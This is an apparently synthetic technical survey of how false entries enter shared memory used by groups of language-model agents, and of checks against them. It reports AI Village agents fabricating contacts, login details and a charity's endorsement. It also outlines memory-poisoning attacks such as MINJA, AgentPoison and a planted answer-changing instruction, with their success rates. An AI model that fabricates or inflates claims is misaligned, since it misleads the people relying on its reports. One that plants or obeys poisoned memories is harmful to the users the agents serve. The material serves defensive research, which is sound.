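# Verification and trust models for language-model agents that write to shared memory

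## How shared memory works and how false entries get in

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. Agents that work in a group often keep their notes in a shared memory, a persistent store that several agents read from and write to. Each item in the store, called an entry, is a sentence, a record, or a link between two things. Agents use each other's entries as premises, so one agent's false entry can mislead the others. Verification here means checking entries before or after other agents use them. These checks rely on a trust model, which is a set of assumptions about which agents, programs or people behave correctly.

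Shared memory is already a commercial product. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) covered Salesforce's version in December. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores of ordinary files that several agents can use with different access rights. For example, a company-wide store can be read-only while each user's own store accepts writes. The Chinese technology company Tencent launched a test version of its Team Memory in August. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) notes that a wrong fact in shared notes affects the whole team, whereas one in a single agent's notes only makes one person repeat an explanation. Practitioners were already asking how the product would handle wrong facts.

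### Why agents keep notes outside the model, and why they pool them

A language model stores information in its weights, the numbers that training fixes, and in its context window, the text in front of it at a given moment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, explains why neither makes a good long-term record. A fact in the weights has no separate location where someone could look it up, delete it or trace its source, and editing the weights to change one fact can damage others. The context window empties between sessions, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long one. An external store requires a lookup each time, but a person or a program can inspect an entry, correct it and, at least in principle, undo it.

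Agents share memory because their jobs overlap. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose update to a billing record affects a planning agent's schedule, an analytics agent's dashboard and a compliance system's audit trail. A research agent's finding may likewise matter hours or days later to agents that verify it or write it up. Sharing memory can also improve the agents' work. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which agents that shared memories built up a more varied store and did better on open-ended tasks.

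Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that share too little memory repeat one another's errors and lose one another's discoveries, while agents that share too much grow alike, make the same mistakes and spread false memories further. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) lists three usual layouts: a private memory for each agent, a central store that works like a common blackboard, and a hybrid in which agents keep their own observations and share a summary of the state of the world. Any layout with a shared part raises the problem of consistency, roughly the question of which version of a fact each agent sees. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) consider this the most pressing open problem in the field.

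### One write, step by step

Suppose a customer emails a company to say that she has moved from Leeds to Bristol. A support agent reads the email, which is its observation, and judges the fact worth keeping. It then drafts a proposed update, which is one or more new or changed entries that it asks the system to store. The agent that proposes an update is called the update's contributor.

Margalit and colleagues represent an update to shared memory as a tuple, w = (a, c, s, t, p). Here *a* is the agent that writes the entry, *c* is the content, *s* is the scope (who may read it), *t* is its place in time, and *p* is its provenance (where it came from and which earlier entries the agent derived it from). Many systems store little more than the content. Ding and colleagues found that systems mostly choose what to store by how notable or compressible it is, not by whether anyone could later trace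 or correct it.

The next step, if it happens, is review by an auditor, an agent that checks another agent's proposed update. In the simplest arrangement, each auditor votes 1 to accept or 0 to reject, and a rule such as a weighted majority turns the votes into a decision. A program or a person can review updates instead, but often nobody does. Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate". Of the 435 works they cover, 269 deal with retrieval, 200 with writing and only 87 with validation, and most of those 87 handle it only by filtering what agents retrieve. In a system that Cuadros and colleagues document, an automatic memory file held three false entries that were plausible enough to survive until a later audit. They report no error rate because nobody had counted the total number of entries.

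A commit makes a proposed update visible to other agents as accepted content. If M is the memory before the commit and Δ is the update, the memory after it is Merge(M, Δ), where Merge depends on the kind of store. A careful system keeps Δ in a separate area until the commit. After the commit, other agents usually see the entry without the discussion that led to it, so a guess reads like an established fact.

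Retrieval is the selection of stored entries to show an agent during a task. For example, a dispatch agent may request the customer's address before sending her parcel. Margalit and colleagues say the result should depend not only on the query, as in ordinary similarity search, but also on the requesting agent's identity, the access rules, and which version of the fact is current.

The dispatch agent then uses the address it retrieved, sends the parcel to Bristol, and may well record that it did so. This new observation seems to confirm the address. If the address were false, the memory would now hold two entries supporting it, both from the same mistake. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses the term memory contamination for this process, in which invented facts accumulate in an agent's memory and the errors compound over a long run of work. It happens even with one agent and no attacker. In *Self-Cleaning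 and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies a store that an agent writes to itself, the hostile majority that outweighs the truth is made up of the agent's own past records. *Memory Contagion* (2026) found that bias also passed from stored experiences to later agents when 20% of the memories were biased, though not in every agent system. The bias passed mainly through the content of the memories and much less through how the system selected them. The damage is harder to undo than to cause, and only 27 of the works that Ding and colleagues surveyed offer a way to roll back a bad entry or its consequences.

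### Text as vectors, facts as edges

According to *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, shared memories often take the form of vectors. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The system does the same with the query *q* and compares it with each entry *e*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

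cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system returns the *k* entries with the highest similarity.

Suppose the company's store holds three entries: "Customer 118's parcels go to Leeds", "Customer 118's parcels go to Bristol" and "Refunds take five working days". The dispatch agent asks where to ship customer 118's order, and suppose the entries' similarities to that query are 0.88, 0.87 and 0.21. The search correctly ranks both addresses far above the refund rule, but if *k* is 1, it returns only the first entry and the parcel goes to Leeds. Similarity measures what a text is about, so it can't show which address is true or which is newer.

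The other common form is a graph, where an entry is an edge that joins two things by a named relation: (subject, relation, object). An agent retrieves facts by starting at one thing and following edges. A good small example comes from Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EquiMem*, who used ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The task is to put a hot mug in a cabinet. An agent has just picked the mug up, and the memory holds these edges:

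- (mug_1, located_in, countertop_1)
- (mug_1, state, picked_up)

Another edge should follow once an agent has put the mug in the microwave. Instead, one agent skipped that step when planning and proposed (mug_1, state, hot), along with edges that placed the mug in the cabinet. The names were right and the relations ordinary, so a filter that checked only the wording accepted the edges. Other agents retrieved them, concluded that the task was complete and stopped. The mug was still cold, and the run scored zero.

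A graph makes some conflicts easier for a program to find, because two locations for one mug are stored under the same relation. The graph still needs a rule that a mug can be in only one place, or the store will keep both edges.

### Mistaken, agreeable, misled, hostile or colluding

An agent may be unreliable for several reasons, and the damage it can do depends on whether it is proposing or reviewing an update.

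| Kind of agent | As contributor | As auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Proposes an invented fact or a bad inference in good faith | Approves a false entry, or rejects a true one, because its own knowledge is wrong |
| Overly agreeable | Writes what the group or the memory already seems to hold | Approves what a confident author proposes, even against evidence it has retrieved |
| Honest, with poisoned input | Copies a planted falsehood from a document, a web page or an earlier entry | Checks the update faithfully against a source that an attacker has altered |
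| Hostile | Composes fluent false entries that pass review and turn up in many searches | Approves false entries, or blocks everything a particular contributor proposes |
| Colluding | Proposes entries that its partners have agreed to support | Votes with its partners, or supplies false evidence for them, whatever the entry's merit |

Memory poisoning is the deliberate placing of false or harmful entries in an agent's memory. The attacker may need no access to the memory store. Meng and colleagues cite MINJA, an attack that corrupts an agent's memory through ordinary queries alone. The agent stores the result by following its normal procedure, so a check on who wrote the entry identifies an honest agent instead of the attacker. The entry can also go unused until long after the attacker has gone.

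Collusion is easy to confuse with correlated errors because the votes look the same. Colluding agents coordinate to get an update accepted or rejected whatever its merit. Agents with correlated errors vote honestly and without coordinating, but they make the same mistakes, for example because they run on the same model. Adding more auditors of the same kind therefore helps less than their number suggests.

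An agent can also move between rows of the table. Meng and colleagues point out that the same agent may behave honestly in one context and badly in another, depending on its prompt, the state of the memory or the identity of the other agents. Designers have two broad ways of coping with this. One is to plan for a limited number of Byzantine agents, which may behave in any way, including maliciously, and to require a quorum, enough matching votes that these agents cannot decide the outcome. The other is zero-trust, which means not presuming in advance that any agent is honest. Some or all agents may be honest, but the design cannot depend on knowing which.

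### The failures that recur

The cold mug is an example of a locally plausible but globally inconsistent entry, which reads well alone but contradicts what the memory already holds. No check that looks only at the update can catch such an entry. Meng and colleagues argue that these entries become the main kind of error as a memory grows. This makes sense because a larger memory contains more that a new entry could contradict and more that an auditor could overlook.

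Sycophantic approval means accepting an unchecked update because its author or the group seems confident. Meng and colleagues illustrate it with the film *E.T.*, which Steven Spielberg directed. One agent confidently states that Tobe Hooper directed it, and a second agrees completely. A third has doubts but will not push back against the other two, so the error goes into memory. Errors can also get in through free-riding, in which an auditor saves effort by approving an update without checking it, expecting others to check. Making checks easier might reduce free-riding but not sycophantic approval, because a sycophantic agent may already have the evidence.

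Confidence can also keep a true entry out. In a variation on the same example, one agent suggests Spielberg but adds "I think", and two others confidently overrule it, so a useful fact never enters the memory. Programs can reject true entries too. In another household task, an automatic check rejected an edge that placed an apple "inside" a fridge because earlier edges had used the relation "located_in" and the program had not yet learned that the two were compatible. This did little harm because the memory already held the fact in other words, but rejecting a new fact in the same way would have left a gap.

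Sometimes every agent hedges and the group writes nothing to shared memory. For example, one agent wonders if it was Hooper, another cannot find evidence, and a third is also unsure. Holding back is right if the evidence is missing. It is a failure if one of the agents could have supplied the answer, and later agents then have to start again because the memory is empty. A test that counts only the false entries a defence stops will miss both this failure and the wrongful rejection of correct entries, so a system that refuses every update would get a perfect score.

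A stale entry can overwrite a newer one even when no agent has made anything up. The problem starts when one agent updates a shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one, as Margalit and colleagues describe. If the second agent then writes its copy back, the old address replaces the new one. Keeping both versions avoids the overwriting but leaves later agents to choose between them.

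Timestamps and links from old versions to new ones help, as long as the correction is stored. Margalit and colleagues found a problem with this in MemClaw, the commercial memory service they built and tested. The service first rejected near-duplicates, then checked for contradictions and marked old entries as out of date. A correction often repeats the old entry with one word changed, so the service could reject it as a duplicate before checking it for contradictions.

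### Where does Alice work?

Several of these failures occur together in an example that Meng and colleagues take from LoCoMo, a benchmark for memory over long conversations. The question is where Alice works now. The memory holds two relevant facts from different sessions: Alice moved to Boston in March, and she started a new job at a tech company in April.

An agent can propose an unsupported entry even when no attacker is involved. For example, an agent proposes the entry that Alice works in San Francisco because she joined a tech company and many tech companies have their headquarters there. It reports very high confidence. The model has filled a gap in the conversation with an association from its training, but the entry is still grammatical, reasoned and specific.

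One auditor has retrieved the entry about Boston but raises no objection. The others have searched for Alice's new job or her company and found nothing that names a city, so they have no evidence against the claim. Meng and colleagues expect that a vote would pass the San Francisco entry unanimously. That would look like strong support, even though one auditor withheld the only relevant evidence and the rest had none. A later agent that asks about Alice's workplace would find San Francisco at the top of its results.

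A reviewer that reads only the proposed sentence cannot catch this, but one that compares it with the memory might. EquiMem's method of scoring updates is based on this kind of comparison. The benchmark counts Boston as the correct answer, but "Alice works in Boston" is also an inference. The conversation establishes only a move and a job, so she might work remotely for a company in San Francisco or commute to another town. The new entry lacks support, and the old entries make a different answer more likely, but they do not strictly contradict it.

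A cautious agent could store the two facts and add that nobody has named her workplace. It could also write "probably Boston" and record both facts as provenance, so that a later agent can see how the conclusion was reached and revise it. A rule that admits only what a source states outright would keep out both San Francisco and Boston, along with much useful knowledge that, like Boston, has to be inferred. *ConsistencyGate*, which filters facts as an agent writes them, reduced contamination in its tests, but it also rejected some true facts, mostly ones the source only implied.

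Every remedy depends on a trusted component, the part of the system that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. A vote depends on having enough honest auditors who will speak up. A check against the existing memory depends on that memory being right. If Alice has since moved to San Francisco and nobody has recorded the move, the check will favour the old entry over the correction. Provenance depends on whatever records it. Margalit and colleagues could trace all 50 of the four-step chains of derived entries they tested back to the right writers, but even a perfect record of who wrote an entry doesn't establish whether it is true. A person who approves each entry can also be misled. For every scheme that protects a shared memory, we therefore need to ask which component the group must trust and what happens if that component is wrong.

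## False entries without an attacker: agreeable reviewers and shared mistakes

Agents can fill a shared memory with false entries even when all of them are trying to do their jobs. The evidence comes from several settings, none of which is a controlled test of many agents writing to one store. The AI Village, a public experiment, has many agents and lasting records but no controls. Studies of debate and of late corrections are controlled, but their agents only hold a conversation and leave no lasting record. A study of error in a growing store has controls and a lasting record, but only one agent writes to the store.

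### What agents in the AI Village write down

The research group AI Digest runs the AI Village, where models from several companies pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and all of them share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 19 models and 16 goals between April and December of that year. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

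Each agent keeps its own memory file, but all the agents share the chat, documents and a searchable history. At the start of a session, the agent's prompt includes its memory file and the recent chat. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file. When the file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version and works from that. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) puts the limit at 7,500 characters.

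Kozobarich found that this shortening preserves conclusions better than the doubts attached to them. Within a session, an agent that notices a discrepancy can check its action log. After several rounds of shortening, it may have only a line claiming that it checked a document thoroughly, with no record of what it checked. The agents also write guides and lists of lessons, but later agents never open them, so they miss any corrections stored there and learn the same lessons again.

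An accurate memory entry can become false when an agent summarizes it. OpenAI's model o3 may be an example. When it could not find real data, it often made up plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. For instance, when it got stuck opening a Twitter account, it invented a name and password. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, suspects that when o3 compressed its memory, it lost the information that the data was invented.

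### How one agent's error became the group's

While the agents were organising an event, o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Every other agent came to accept the list as real, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. AI Digest removed o3 from the Village after it had repeatedly spread invented information for months.

Another error began with a real reply from a charity. Several Claude agents were promoting a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they emailed charities about it. Heifer International turned down both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the group that this counted as "social proof". The agents then stored a note to mention the supposed endorsement in all future outreach. Over dozens of emails the claim grew, until Opus 4.1 was writing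 that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

Opus 4.1 had received a refusal itself and had understood it. When Tekofsky looked at its memory file, the file contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof, and every prompt included the two entries. Better retrieval would not have helped, because the true entry was already in the prompt. The agent needed something to compare the entries and flag the conflict.

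The false version was also more useful for winning over charities, so these errors may not have been entirely innocent. AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Stated intent was therefore rare, but an agent can also produce convenient falsehoods without stating that it intends to.

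An agent can also give up a true belief. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a case from 27 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had replied to a comment that Davis left on its blog. Sonnet 4.5 confused itself with Opus 4.5, searched its own blog for the comment, found nothing and announced that the comment did not seem to exist. Opus 4.5 pointed out that the comment would be on its own blog, not Sonnet's. But when it checked, it misread the website's reply window and concluded that it had imagined its reply. It published a post about this supposed hallucination and corrected itself only after a reader told it that the replies were there. Opus 4.5 had checked the source, as a good auditor should, but a confident accusation seems to have shaped how it read an ambiguous screen.

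Corrections from people do not always reach the memory either. In one incident Kozobarich describes, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it did not exist, they interpreted this as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their search as evidence that the document existed. In another case, the agents voted Claude Code out of a game after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real, and the agents acknowledged this in the chat. One of them still recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

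A more recent case suggests that newer models have similar trouble. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed play money on a prediction market, and someone broke into its account. Another agent, GLM-5.2, then described messages from people who wanted the loan repaid as a coordinated pressure campaign, and the agents stored that description. The next day, Opus 4.5 found its own earlier message about sending the money to the creditor, which did not fit the stored description, and suspected that someone had hacked or impersonated it. The episode began with a real break-in, and this reconstruction comes from one viewer, floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. If the reconstruction is right, the harmful entry was an interpretation, and checking individual facts would probably not have caught it.

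These cases don't show how often such errors happen, because the Village runs only one copy of each model, with one history. Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs. She also reports that the agents of late 2025 were generally more truthful than those of the spring, and that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources.

### How often a correct agent gives way

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured agreeableness between agents under controlled conditions. They tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) and CommonsenseQA. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then read one another's answers and reasons and answered again, for five rounds. In some runs, a language-model judge chose the final answer.

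The main measure starts from the questions on which the agents first disagreed and at least one of them was right. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of these questions on which the group failed to end in unanimous agreement on the correct answer, or, where there was a judge, on which the judge chose wrongly. The rates, in per cent, were:

| Debaters | MMLU Pro, no judge | MMLU Pro, judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge |
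|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 62.7 | 45.8 | 81.7 | 41.3 |
| Two Llama | 62.1 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 41.2 |
| One of each | 55.3 | 41.6 | 80.4 | 35.5 |
| Three Qwen | 31.7 | 36.4 | 43.4 | 50.0 |
| Three Llama | 36.6 | 31.3 | 49.4 | 38.9 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 27.5 | 36.8 | 43.3 | 59.1 |

Without a judge, the rate also counts groups that still disagreed at the end, so it overstates how often a correct agent gave way. The rates for groups of three may be lower partly because the correct agents can already be in the majority. Even so, two-agent debates ended in wrong answers often enough to cancel the benefit of a second opinion. Two Qwen agents scored 83.6% on CommonsenseQA, while one Qwen agent alone scored 85.5%. Three Qwen agents did better than one on MMLU Pro, scoring 72.1% against 66.5%.

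An agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded or may simply be agreeing. To tell these apart, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score each reply from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the CommonsenseQA settings, debaters that more often abandoned correct answers also scored higher for echoing (correlation 0.90). For judges, the correlation between wrong choices and echoing was 0.64. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a grader may count any switch to another agent's answer as an echo. Echoing also increased in later rounds, so Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

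They then used eight versions of the instructions to vary how agreeable the agents were, from level 1, a "troublemaker" told to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, to level 8, a "peacemaker" told to please the others even at the expense of the facts. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA over 45 combinations of instructions, and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1% over 81 combinations. The instructions mattered more on MMLU Pro, where the Qwen-Llama pair's best and worst combinations were 5.9 points apart.

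Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and contrary agents. Their best group of three on CommonsenseQA combined a peacemaker with troublemakers, but their best Qwen–Llama pair was two troublemakers. With no instructions about agreeableness, the two kinds of pair scored 83.6% and 81.0% on CommonsenseQA, and even the best of many combinations added only about one point at most. The evidence against using only agreeable agents is much stronger than the evidence for any particular mix.

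These agents had no memory beyond the debate. If a system stored the result of each debate, every one that collapsed into a wrong consensus would add a false entry. The judge's instructions made little difference to accuracy, even when they told it to be sycophantic, but this may not hold for an auditor that reviews a single proposed update. A judge choosing between two opposing answers cannot agree with both sides, whereas the auditor has only one contributor to agree with, so agreeing is easier.

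### When old errors wash out and when they take over

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* examines what happens after a false entry enters the store. The experiment used a made-up company and financial figure, so no model could know the answer from its training. The store began with ten entries, either one or nine of which gave the figure with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the system drew eight entries at random, asked the agent for the figure, and added the agent's answer to the store. It never deleted any entries.

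Let f be the share of the *n* entries that are false. The agent's contribution is its copy function, γ(φ), which is the probability that it gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved entries is false. Averaging over the random draws gives γ_eff(f), the probability that the next entry will be false. The expected change in f at each step is then approximately

(γ_eff(f) − f) / n

The share of false entries in the store tends to move toward the rate at which the agent produces false answers. Each new entry changes that share less as the store grows.

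Stores mostly ended up at one extreme or the other, either largely false or largely true. Of 220 runs that began with nine false entries out of ten, about 79% ended mostly false, and only 3.6% ended between about 31% and 51% false. In two runs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the first search returned seven false entries out of eight. In one run, the model answered correctly anyway, then wrote the truth 148 times out of 150 and left a store that was 7% false. In the other, it copied the falsehood at the first step and left a store that was 99.4% false, the highest share possible because the one original true entry could not be deleted.

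Larger models were also affected. In tests of frontier models, 85% of runs ended mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prior knowledge reduced copying. In a version with the capitals of 36 real places, models that saw only false entries copied them 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

If a small share *f* of entries is false and each search returns *k* entries, a search includes a false entry with probability of about *kf*. If the agent then copies it with probability *γ*, the next entry is false with probability of about *kfγ*. A rare error should therefore spread only when *γ* is greater than 1/*k*, which is one in eight when each search returns eight entries. This rule correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs on real capitals. It depends on random retrieval, one new entry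 per step and no deletion.

When a store starts out mostly false, a model's average tendency doesn't reliably predict how a run will end. Four of the five models tended on average to reduce the false share from its 90% starting point, yet most of their runs ended mostly false. Chance in the first few steps seems to matter a great deal. In 12 of an initial 15 runs, the direction of change after two steps matched the final outcome. The study found no mechanism that explains why the outcome is settled so early.

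Early corrections therefore worked better than late ones. The experimenters had the system write the true answer at 15 of the 150 steps. When these corrections came first, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last and 47% when there were none. Each figure comes from 15 runs, but the order was the same in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule. Adding one true entry to a store of n entries multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), which cuts it by about 9% when n is 10 and by 0.6% when n is 159.

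Some common defences did badly. A filter that admitted only answers that agreed with the majority helped or did no harm when the store was mostly true. When the store was mostly false, the filter rejected corrections, and every model's store ended up about 99% false. Labels showing where entries came from changed nothing unless they were correlated with the truth.

Searching by similarity made memory that started mostly true or mostly false more likely to stay that way. When 10% of entries were false at the start, it cut the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3%. When 90% were false, that share rose from about 90% to 100%. The search kept returning the same eight entries, whether they were true or false.

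A badly contaminated store can still be repaired if it has kept every entry. When 90% of a store's entries were false, Gemma answered correctly after only 19% of single searches, but for 62.5% of the questions it answered correctly at least once in eight searches. A system that overwrites old entries could lose the correct ones altogether. If several agents wrote to one store, the same calculation should apply with an average of their copy functions, although the study tested only one writer at a time.

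### Different models, the same failure

Hiding the agents' answers from one another should reduce sycophantic approval, because an agent cannot echo an answer it has not seen, but it does not reduce correlated errors. The usual remedy for those is to use models from different developers, though *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* suggests that its effect is limited. The paper's five main models came from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Alibaba, and each worked with its own store, yet they still tended to fail on the same topics. The average correlation between their outcomes was between 0.53 and 0.65, although individual pairs ranged from 0.18 to 0.99.

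When *m* models have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. The four extra models add less than half of one independent model, which is why correlated errors weaken a majority vote. The figure applies to stores that began with the same planted falsehood, so it reflects how models respond to the same bad evidence more than mistakes in their own knowledge. Auditors that all consult one contaminated memory are in much the same position.

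In debates run by Yao and colleagues, mixing models also brought little benefit by itself. Without a judge, a Qwen agent and a Llama agent scored 65.8% on MMLU Pro, slightly below the 66.6% scored by two Qwen agents. Replacing one of three Qwen agents with Llama raised the score from 72.1% to 73.0%. Llama was weaker on its own, so a mixed group had to make up for its lower accuracy before it could show any gain.

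In the Village, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 made up roughly the same achievements for the benefits tool. Tekofsky describes 3.7 Sonnet as arriving at them independently. But the two models come from the same developer and the agents shared a chat, so it is hard to tell whether the models tend to invent similar claims or the claims spread from one agent to another.

Agents can also err together because they rely on the same evidence. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which two agents rejected a suspicious request. Both relied on the same signal of identity, which might have been compromised, and then treated their agreement as extra confirmation. They happened to be right, but they had only one piece of evidence between them, and replacing one agent with a different model would not have changed that.

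### When corrections arrive late

A verifier needs time to read a claim, look for evidence and reply, and in the meantime the group may have changed its mind. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, shows mathematically that this delay can make a group's beliefs swing back and forth. The model treats each belief as a number and follows its error, the distance from the truth. In a network where influence runs equally in both directions, the calculation splits into separate equations of the form

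x(t + 1) = a·x(t) − β·x(t − δ)

Here x(t) is the error at round *t*, *a* is the fraction of the error that remains after discussion, β is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in rounds. Agents that constantly push towards a false value add a fixed term, which changes where the group settles but not whether it does.

Suppose a group's estimate has been 10 units too high for three rounds, discussion alone changes nothing (a = 1), and the verifier responds to the estimate from two rounds earlier. With a correction strength of 0.8, the error over the next eight rounds is 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9 and 21.5. Each swing is larger than the last because the verifier keeps correcting an error that is already gone. With a strength of 0.3, the error overshoots slightly, to −2.6, and then shrinks towards zero.

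As *a* approaches 1, the correction strength has to stay below

2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two and about 0.285 for five. If the agents also receive one another's messages late, by the same number of rounds, their neighbours' influence counts towards the same limit. This could matter for a shared memory, because agents that communicate through stored notes often read them late.

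Itkin tested the idea on six language models with eight numerical questions. An outside program calculated the corrections, with a strength of 0.5, and the agents were prompted to follow them along with their peers' estimates. With a lag of five rounds, the group's average swung to both sides of the true value in 96% to 100% of runs for five of the models, and in 58% for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo. With no lag, this happened in at most 4% of runs for any model. The experiment shows that language models will pass on a delayed correction and overshoot. Because the program imposed the correction rule, the experiment does not show that an ordinary verifier, which comments in words, would have the same effect.

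The first version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) reported that the effect disappeared when agents answered factual questions and had evidence to check their answers against. It attributed this to truth acting as an absorbing boundary, meaning that agents cannot overshoot a correct factual answer the way they can overshoot the true value of an estimate.

The September revision no longer supports that conclusion. Itkin shows that the argument works only if nothing keeps pushing the group back towards error. With a constant push, an error that can never fall below zero may still cycle, for example through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and back to 0. A persistently mistaken agent could supply such a push.

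A new experiment did not settle the matter either. Three agents discussed 400 factual questions alongside four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers, and a verifier with access to evidence responded either at once or five rounds late. The agents often declined to answer, and depending on how those refusals are counted, the delay could have made the errors swing more or less. The delay did not obviously reduce accuracy. With immediate verification, about 60% of answers on one set of questions and 78% on the other were correct, compared with 61% and 79% with the delay. The experiment used a single model and had no condition without a verifier, so it cannot show whether checking against facts prevents oscillation.

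Itkin tested language models only in conversation. In a shared memory, the result is most likely to apply to entries that agents adjust incrementally, such as forecasts, cost estimates or stock levels. One precaution would be to store each correction with the version of the entry that the verifier checked. If another agent has since changed the entry, the system can have the correction rechecked before applying it.

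## Comparing lines of reasoning before trusting an entry: A-MemGuard and EDV

An attacker who plants an entry in an agent's memory wants it to look harmless until a particular task brings it up. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note telling an agent always to put urgent-looking emails first. The note reads like ordinary office advice, but when a phishing email arrives, it steers the agent towards the attacker's message. The paper cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors built on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries. According to *MemPoison* (2026), detection is difficult because a check at the time of writing has to judge a plausible record without knowing which other records agents will later retrieve alongside it.

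A true entry can still mislead. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents genuine records of success from one setting. Checking the facts in each record would have found no errors, but the researchers arranged the records so that the agents would apply the same policy too widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then chose correctly in 99.4% of cases inside the original setting and 26.7% of cases outside it.

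Published attacks often succeed. On multiple-choice tasks, Pan and colleagues measured average success rates across five kinds of attack, ranging from 35.2% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that MINJA succeeded 90.7% of the time against a health-records agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. In *HEAMS* (2026), an agent followed the poisoned memory in 60% of 360 attacks without any checks, and in 11.4% when a language model screened entries at both storage and retrieval. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that agents are easier to exploit when they write to and retrieve from memory more aggressively, and that existing defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions in text that an agent reads) do not cover memory poisoning.

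### How A-MemGuard finds an outlier

A-MemGuard does its checking at retrieval, when the task is known. The agent receives a query and retrieves the *k* most relevant entries; Wei and colleagues mostly used four. For each entry separately, the model works out how it would respond if guided by that entry alone. It then reduces this reasoning to a chain of things and relations:

ρᵢ = (e₁ –r₁→ e₂ –r₂→ … → e_L)

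A scoring function S compares each chain with the whole set, and the agent keeps an entry only if its chain's score is no higher than a threshold τ:

S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρₖ}) ≤ τ

In the main version, a language model writes a consensus plan from all the chains, then compares each chain with that plan and gives a yes or no, so nobody has to choose τ. Wei and colleagues also tried measuring distances between vectors, but no threshold gave both good security and good accuracy.

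The system stores rejected chains in a separate memory of "lessons". Before the agent acts, the system converts the agent's plan into a chain and looks for similar lessons. If it finds any, it shows them to the agent as mistakes to avoid, and the agent revises its plan. This is meant to stop the agent from storing a bad outcome as a precedent and repeating it.

In one worked example, the agent had to say what is essential to societal security, and the correct option was identity. Two of the four retrieved memories supported that answer. A third was a planted instruction to change the answer whenever the question contained a certain word. The fourth was a legitimate note about sovereignty and political security. The judge rejected the planted instruction, but also rejected the legitimate note because it did not bear directly on the question.

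The prompt also has the judge check whether each chain is safe, so the method does not rely on agreement alone. An instruction to scramble an answer looks odd by itself, but the judge can only spot an entry such as a wrong postal address by comparing it with the other entries.

### Attack success and the cost to ordinary work

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each with two retrieval systems, DPR and REALM. One agent managed health records and another answered questions from StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning. The attack, AgentPoison, placed entries directly in memory. The table gives the attack's final success rate (how often it changed the outcome of the task) and the agent's accuracy on ordinary queries, both as percentages, first without the defence and then with it.

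| Model and retriever | Health records, attack | Health records, accuracy | StrategyQA, attack | StrategyQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 to 36.2 | 83.0 to 71.3 | 36.0 to 23.3 | 63.0 to 76.7 |
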